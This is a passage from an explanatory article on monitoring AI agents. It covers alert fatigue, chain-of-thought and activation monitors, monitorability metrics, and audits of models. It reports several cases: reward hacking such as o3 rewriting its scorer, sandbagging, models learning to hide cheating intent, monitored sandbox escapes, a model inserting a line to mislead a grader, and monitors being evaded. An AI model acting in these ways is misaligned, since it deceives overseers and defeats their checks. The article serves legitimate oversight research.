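The model made a third as many false alarms per patient without sepsis in Cleveland, but its alerts there were less likely to be right because sepsis was rarer. The threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four sites, so a threshold that works well at one hospital may work badly at another. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

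Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that per-patient results overstate the new model's performance. Across 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, the model raised about six false alerts for each true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each prediction, which is closer to what clinicians experience. They used the version without local tuning, which probably made the results worse.

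After a patient's first alert, hospitals often mute further alerts for that patient for some hours. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that with muting, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this is probably because an early false alert blocks the later one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A monitor that stops reporting on an agent's session after a reviewer dismisses its first alarm could fail in the same way.

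### How people respond to false alarms

Axelsson expected that low precision would lead a security officer to ignore alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Research in hospitals supports this. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of work in intensive care, reports that up to 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically unimportant, and that responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off.

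Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where people have too much work or must put too much effort into telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, where people stop reacting to an alert because they have seen it so often. Hiring more reviewers might relieve overload but would do less about an alert that keeps repeating.

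Interviews with intensive care nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* contain signs of both. One nurse described simply silencing an alarm that had sounded for the same patient for days. Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Somebody had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but did not recover as well as the staff had hoped.

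Staff may not complain about poor alerts because they have stopped relying on them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians said that poor alerts caused them little fatigue for this reason. Attackers can also exploit alarm fatigue. Axelsson mentions long-standing advice in security circles to defeat an alarm system in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

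Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and a bedside alarm interrupts a nurse in a way that a queue of transcripts doesn't interrupt a reviewer, so the size of the effect could be quite different for AI monitoring. The hospital research also suggests that fatigue can be reduced. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and adjust them to individual patients, which also reduced false alarms. However, nurses often leave the default settings in place.

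Human reviewers act as the last stage of a cascade, so its recall falls when they dismiss true alarms. If tired reviewers dismiss one in five of the 81 true alarms from the two-stage monitor, about 65 of the original 100 cases are caught. A company can measure how often reviewers make this mistake by slipping known bad transcripts into their queue and counting how many they catch.

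## Experiments on monitors that read actions and reasoning

The transcript example used a made-up monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Researchers measure real monitors by having a language model read another model's transcripts and counting the monitor's mistakes. The transcripts usually contain misbehaviour that someone has planted or already labelled.

### How one language model monitors another

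According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced model now typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release. The monitor is often an ordinary model given a prompt that contains the material to review, a description of the behaviour to look for and the format of the verdict.

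*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for agents that fix software bugs. The monitor receives the bug description, its own recent advice, the agent's steps since the last check and the action the agent is about to take. It then chooses one of two verdicts. "Advisory" lets the action run and adds advice for later steps. "Replacement" discards the action and makes the agent try again, and is meant for an agent that is stuck, repeating a failed approach or about to make things worse. Cadence waits longer before its next check after an advisory verdict and returns to frequent checks after a replacement.

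A preliminary experiment with fixed intervals suggests why this helps. Checking every three steps instead of every 15 raised the success rate from 14% to 24% on tasks that the agent had failed alone, but made little difference on tasks it had solved alone. In the main test of 300 tasks, Cadence helped one agent solve 76 more tasks and another solve 47 more. Some of the improvement may come from the help of a better model, since in the preliminary experiment the agent ran on GPT-5-mini and the monitor on the newer GPT-5.2. Cadence also looks for agents in difficulty, whereas the agent in the database case was making good progress.

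Many monitors score how suspicious a transcript looks, for example from 0 to 100, instead of giving a verdict. The operator then sets a threshold, for instance at a score that only 5% of harmless transcripts reach, and the monitor flags every transcript at or above it.

### What reading the reasoning adds

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a test on a model still being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model sometimes cheated to get the score, which is called reward hacking. A second model monitored it and caught more of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

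OpenAI's later paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found much lower scores for monitors that read only actions. It tested two small models that process a text several times internally before writing each word. On a legal task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93% with four internal passes to 32% with eight, but the score for the larger model stayed above 95%.

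Reading the reasoning helps because an edit to a file often looks like ordinary work until the agent explains what it is for. But when a monitor finds bad reasoning, developers are tempted to train that reasoning away. Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. The models could avoid the penalty by either not cheating or not writing about it, and they learned to hide their intent while continuing to cheat.

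A developer who uses a monitor's alarms as a training signal may ruin the monitor. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid strong direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

Even without a penalty, it can be hard to tell whether training has removed a bad habit or only the mention of it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), using "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen when the task doesn't mention grading or oversight. In one test, which gives an agent a reason to falsify its logs, 55% of samples from a late stage of o3's training contained metagaming and 95% contained misaligned actions. In the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could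 not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

As training went on, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be grading it. Noticing this took extensive manual reading, and a monitor with a fixed list of suspicious words would probably have missed it.

### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

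In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally put some of this pressure on its own models. During reinforcement learning, language models called graders read transcripts and help set the reward. For part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders could see the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this when it ran a new system for detecting such errors over past training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

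OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

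An outside safety organisation reviewed a draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was mostly about small or rare effects. If rewording a blind grader's instructions changes 3% of its decisions, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of them. The reviewer multiplied that 1% by the roughly 1.5% of training that might have been affected. If the run used ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), which was only a guess, the result would be equivalent to training directly on 1.5 billion tokens of reasoning.

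The reviewer was more worried about what models might have stopped mentioning. If a model had revealed a wish for power in 0.1% of its sessions, and the accidental grading taught it to leave this out, ordinary tests of monitorability might show no change. The reviewer thought this kind of suppression unlikely, at perhaps 3%. A monitor might still catch such a model when it tried to do something harmful, but the model's developers would have lost an early warning.

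This assessment seems fair, though it depends on trusting OpenAI, as the reviewer acknowledged. Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on unwanted behaviour, and rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons.

### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

METR's MALT is the best-known collection of labelled agent logs. It contains transcripts of advanced models working on METR's test tasks, and in October 2025 METR had people label a subset of them for misbehaviour. METR then tested how well AI models could find the same cases.

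Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated this test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's original test and three newer auditors: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

One case of reward hacking was easy for every auditor to detect. OpenAI's o3 was solving a programming problem when it noticed that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and it changed that code so that it always passed. Its reasoning included the line "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Sandbagging leaves less evidence, because a deliberately bad answer can look like an honest mistake. The people who made the sandbagging transcripts had also typically told a model to sabotage its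 task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the auditors could not read the motive there.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because of the false alarms, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An invented example shows how both can be true. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 400 are bad. An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 320 of those and 480 acceptable ones, so a reviewer meets three false alarms for every two real cases and 80 bad transcripts go unseen. But somebody who knows both rates can work backwards from the 800 flags:

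Prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (R − F) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%

R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. This gives the right answer without anyone knowing which flags are true, but it needs an accurate F. If someone mistakenly set F at 6%, the estimated prevalence from the same 800 flags would be only 2.7%. If misbehaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a small error in F affects the estimate far more than the misbehaviour does.

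Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a differently worded prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's original to keep the results comparable. A company that upgrades its monitoring model would want to check for refusals, since the monitor won't flag a transcript it refuses to read.

METR found another weakness when it used AI models to review about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. Its analyst model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its Claude Code monitor for much the same reason. An agent's reasoning is useful evidence of its intent, but it can also mislead the monitor.

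### How researchers measure monitorability

The results of tests like these depend on both the auditor and the model it audits. Researchers also want to know whether some agents are harder to monitor than others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

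The most common measure comes from OpenAI's 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* and is called g-mean². In its simple form it is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of acceptable cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = R × (1 − F)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Like AUROC, the measure ignores prevalence, which makes it a poor guide to which monitor a company should use. Here are three invented monitors:

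| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | g-mean² | Precision if 0.1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 1.6% |
| Cautious | 60% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 38% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.1% |

The sensitive monitor has the better score, but a team with few reviewers would be much better off with the cautious one. The measure makes more sense for comparing two agents under the same monitor, which is what OpenAI designed it for.

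*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on its tests. A process test uses problems with known solutions and checks whether the model took a valid path. An intervention test changes the input and checks whether the monitor detects the effect on the reasoning.

Intervention tests need a more complicated formula, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives in full. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20% of its attempts at a question, and in 60% when the question comes with a hint that B is correct. The hint accounts for at least 40 of the 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the B answers, but nobody can tell which ones. A good monitor should therefore flag the hint's influence in at least two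 thirds of them. If it flags only half, its estimated recall is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. The formula multiplies this by the geometric mean of the monitor's true negative rates with and without the hint. If both are 90%, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

This goes wrong when the hint has no effect. In 30 attempts with a hint and 30 without, B will often come up slightly more with the hint by chance. The monitor then gets a low score for failing to detect an influence that wasn't there. Guan and colleagues report that this happened in one of OpenAI's tests. Late in a training run, the prompts that were supposed to induce sandbagging had almost stopped working, which made monitorability for sandbagging seem to fall, as if the model were learning to hide its intentions.

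To fix this, they use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the hint has a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect, they don't report a score. With this change, the misleading results disappeared.

A high g-mean² doesn't mean that the reasoning is a complete record of what the model computed, and Guan and colleagues argue that it needn't be. A model that multiplies two long numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can still follow the calculation without that step. Others measure completeness as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adds a test of how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a different score, the square root of legibility times coverage, where coverage is how much of the relevant information the reasoning includes. It reports both the average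 and the worst score over several attempts at each question. The worst score seems more relevant to safety, because an agent whose reasoning usually reveals its plans could still do serious damage on the one occasion it doesn't.

### What makes a model harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the way companies build models affects monitorability, using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor can't read unwritten steps. The second is controllability, or how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to.

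Models that predicted text better after their initial training also solved problems better without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Controllability scores have changed quickly. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that they ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% in a test of 13 models published in March 2026. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens (750 to 1,250). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

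A model that can alter its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so to deceive anyone. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of the life-cycle study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI itself calls both measures imperfect.

Developers have some influence over how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. Инк also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length could sometimes match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to restore monitorability through further training. They reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Monitorability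 improved in models with three kinds of damage to their reasoning, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what damage they were repairing.

### The UK's measurements in December 2026

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these properties in AISI's tests of new models and found many weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main numbers.

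First, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

In another experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model with the code name DERWENT reached 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there, which is a better indication of the combined risk from this model under test conditions.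 The 45% is the better measure of the monitor because it excludes runs in which the model refused.

The results can support an optimistic reading. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. When told to leave a subject out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning showed it openly. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so.

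On the pessimistic reading, monitors are losing much of this advantage. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew about a monitor, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, so the trend isn't confined to one company. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job companies now give it. AISI is less definite, but sees no sign the trends will reverse by themselves.

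Both readings can be right, since one describes the present level and the other the direction of change. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already called the chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and later evidence fits both adjectives. Monitoring reasoning seems most useful for catching harm that takes long planning. It offers less protection against short, simple acts such as deleting a database.

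Astra's record on behaviour is also better than its record on monitorability. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may misbehave less, but if the monitor behind those flags relied on reasoning, some of the fall could come from its reasoning being harder to monitor.

### Known and unknown kinds of misbehaviour

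These experiments measured recall only on kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had already thought of. At the same false positive rate, Hall and Thompson's auditors caught nearly all of one known kind and about 80% of another, so recall on one kind is an unreliable guide to recall on another, even within the same collection. There is no recall figure for kinds that nobody has described, because there is no test set for them.

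Testing a monitor on labelled logs can penalise it for finding a new kind of misbehaviour. If the labellers missed the misbehaviour and marked it acceptable, a monitor that flags it is scored as giving a false positive. It is therefore worth rereading some apparent false alarms before trying to eliminate them.

Another problem with planted cases is that a model told to underperform may reason differently from one that does so for its own reasons. A monitor's failures on these cases are more informative than its successes, because a monitor that misses obvious planted sabotage will probably miss subtler sabotage too, while one that catches it may only have learned what planted sabotage looks like. Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

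Broad instructions may help with unfamiliar problems. When Wang, Ye and colleagues tried LivePlan, a monitor with fixed rules, it gave no guidance in 35 of the 152 tasks that the agent failed. Most of the problems were in the agent's reasoning, which matched no pattern in the rules. For this reason, Cadence avoids listing types of error. A tester can check how well broad instructions generalise by leaving out one kind of misbehaviour when writing them and then testing on that kind, though the tester still has to know about it.

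AI agents that look for unwanted behaviour can extend the search beyond fixed tests. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of both. The agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, first author of AISI's study, gave the personal view that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, "they can usually be caught". That is probably about right for the cases people know of, but the true share caught could be lower because nobody can count the cases that no monitor or person has noticed.

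## Experiments on monitors that read a model's internal activity

A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning, but it still has to compute whatever it does next. Some developers therefore monitor its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers train either a small classifier to recognise one pattern in them or another model to describe them in words.

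### How a linear probe works

The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls it "the dumbest possible technique", but notes that more elaborate attempts to map a model's concepts generally did no better at jobs such as detecting lies. Building and using a probe takes five steps:

1. Run labelled examples through the model, such as sessions with and without cheating, and save the activations from one layer of the network. Each token has its own list of activations, h.
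2. Fit a list of weights, w, and a single number, b, so that w·h + b tends to be high for the cheating examples and low for the others. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
3. Score each token of a new text with sigmoid(w·h + b). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the token scores, for instance by taking their average or the highest one.
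5. Set a threshold, using examples that played no part in the fitting, and flag any text that scores above it.

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose this one has two. They average (2, 1) in the cheating examples and (0, 2) in the honest ones. A quick way to get the weights is to subtract the honest average from the cheating one, which gives w = (2, −1). Setting b to −0.5 then gives a score of exactly 0.5 to a token halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression, a more common method, adjusts w and b to fit the individual examples. Here is the probe at work on a new text of four tokens:

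| Token | Activations | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1.5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (2, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | 0.27 |

The average score is 0.38 and the highest is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the text if it uses the highest score but not if it uses the average. This choice matters more as texts get longer. In a long document, one suspicious sentence may barely raise the average, but using the highest score makes false alarms more likely because a single harmless token can trigger one. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold, a harmless document of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine that do.

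### Why probes cost little to run

The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. If there are 5,000 activations per token, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitoring model that uses 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion, or 20 million times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that using a probe reduces computation by a factor of about a million.

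Linear probes take little compute, but their ability is limited. Anthropic found that they detected jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked much better and outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

Prompting the model with the classification question before reading its activations can also improve a probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* adds a 29-token instruction to classify the user's message and reads the activations at the end of that instruction. This adds little computation because the model reuses its earlier processing of the message. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also recommends prompted probes when developers have the computing power to spare, because these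 probes need less training data and generalise well.

A company that uses a closed model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations, so it depends on the developer to run the probes.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes don't look for misbehaviour by the model, but the study reports their errors in unusual detail. The researchers trained most of the probes on short texts and then tested them on other kinds of text, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. When setting thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

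| | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | Linear probe using the average | Probe using highest scores | Google's selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
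| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 70.5% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 38.5% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, and the probe using the highest score flagged most of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe is a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. In the four-token example, the highest plain average over a window of two tokens would be 0.61, enough to flag the text.

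Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe performed almost as well without those extra resources, so the way a probe combines its scores can partly make up for missing training data.

Flash still had a slightly lower weighted error rate than the selected probe (2.0% against 2.6%), but it cost over 10,000 times as much to run. A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Even if the cascade is only about as accurate as Flash, the saving makes it attractive. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

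### Stopping an answer before it is finished

A probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) tests two ways of doing this on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The software either checks the score once, after 64 tokens, or checks it after every token and acts the first time it crosses the threshold. Checking every token can stop an answer earlier but tends to raise more false alarms. The software can also hold back the answer until the model finishes, so that the user sees none of it if the software refuses, but the user then has to wait.

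OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the classifier pauses a suspicious response and passes it on for a separate check. A false alarm therefore need not end in a refusal. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a study, *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, on how the company trains and deploys monitors that help detect and interrupt policy violations in real time.

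OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't measure how much the activation classifiers contribute. It also doesn't measure recall, because safeguards that had only become stricter would block more too. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users, who can retry their requests on a less capable model.

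OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own agents and also uses activation probes as its first layer.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to cheating by agents. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting and monitoring models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

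Goodfire's researchers studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common sets of agent tasks, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. Their category of reward hacking seems broad. Their examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, but an agent can think about hidden tests and still solve the problem honestly. At these rates, even a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 50–96% of the time.

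The researchers found the internal signal by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples, as in the two-activation example. They then looked for internet texts that produced the strongest signal. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another described a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image for later use.

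Both passages are ordinary prose, so the signal doesn't depend on a quirk of the code examples. But both are about cheating, and an agent that reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it, might produce the same signal as one that cheats. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on honest sessions in which cheating comes up.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed and generalised well beyond their training data. It suggests using the probes to pause training runs while an agent is cheating, and to find faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Finding faulty tasks seems easier to justify now, since a false alarm would only mean that someone inspects a task unnecessarily.

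### Turning activations into text

A probe is designed to detect one specific thing, whereas Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words without anyone specifying what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a short text about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recreate the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor do this accurately.

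The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their texts contained much but not all of the information in the activations.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. To reduce this risk, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the texts' ordinary meaning.

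Another test checked whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer, though the model's behaviour in this artificial test was sensitive to small details. A similar edit to the planned rhyme of a poem worked only about half the time.

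The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They examined 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

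### What NLAs found in audits

During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

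A finding from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to runtime monitoring. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA's texts described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output didn't mention that aim.

The researchers also had AI auditors investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Auditors with an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, but their success depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs that read a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the underlying motive.

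Descriptions from NLAs often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the text the model had been reading and found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's motives cannot be checked against the input in this way, so the researchers recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them.

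The amount of computation required is another obstacle to continuous monitoring. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so checking 50 tokens from a session requires generating about 25,000. Examining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, but a sample can miss the important passage. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, evaluation awareness appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely came from the relevant part of a long response.

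Anthropic says its plain-language techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The audits support this, but the false details limit how far a monitor could rely on NLAs alone. Such a description can still be a good reason to investigate a session, but operators should check it before shutting the session down.

### Are internal signals harder to fake than text?

The main argument for reading activations is that a model can change its words more easily than the computation behind its actions. If a model has to represent a grader in order to mislead it, that representation should be present even when the written reasoning omits it. The Mythos example and the seven evaluations with no written sign of awareness support this, because in them the activations contained relevant information missing from the text. They don't rule out that a model could learn to hide such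 information from activation monitors too.

Evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. *Activation Monitoring* found that probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. Google's selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but it missed about twice as many as Flash when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories. The attacker in Google's tests was a user disguising a request, so the tests provide little evidence about an agent hiding its own plans. They suggest that changing the words can change the activations enough for a probe to miss an attack.

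Some harmful acts may also leave no sign of bad intent. If the coding agent in the database case treats the borrowed token as an ordinary way to fix a failed login, a probe for deception has nothing to detect. A probe for the use of unauthorised credentials might work better, but someone would have to think of that category and collect examples.

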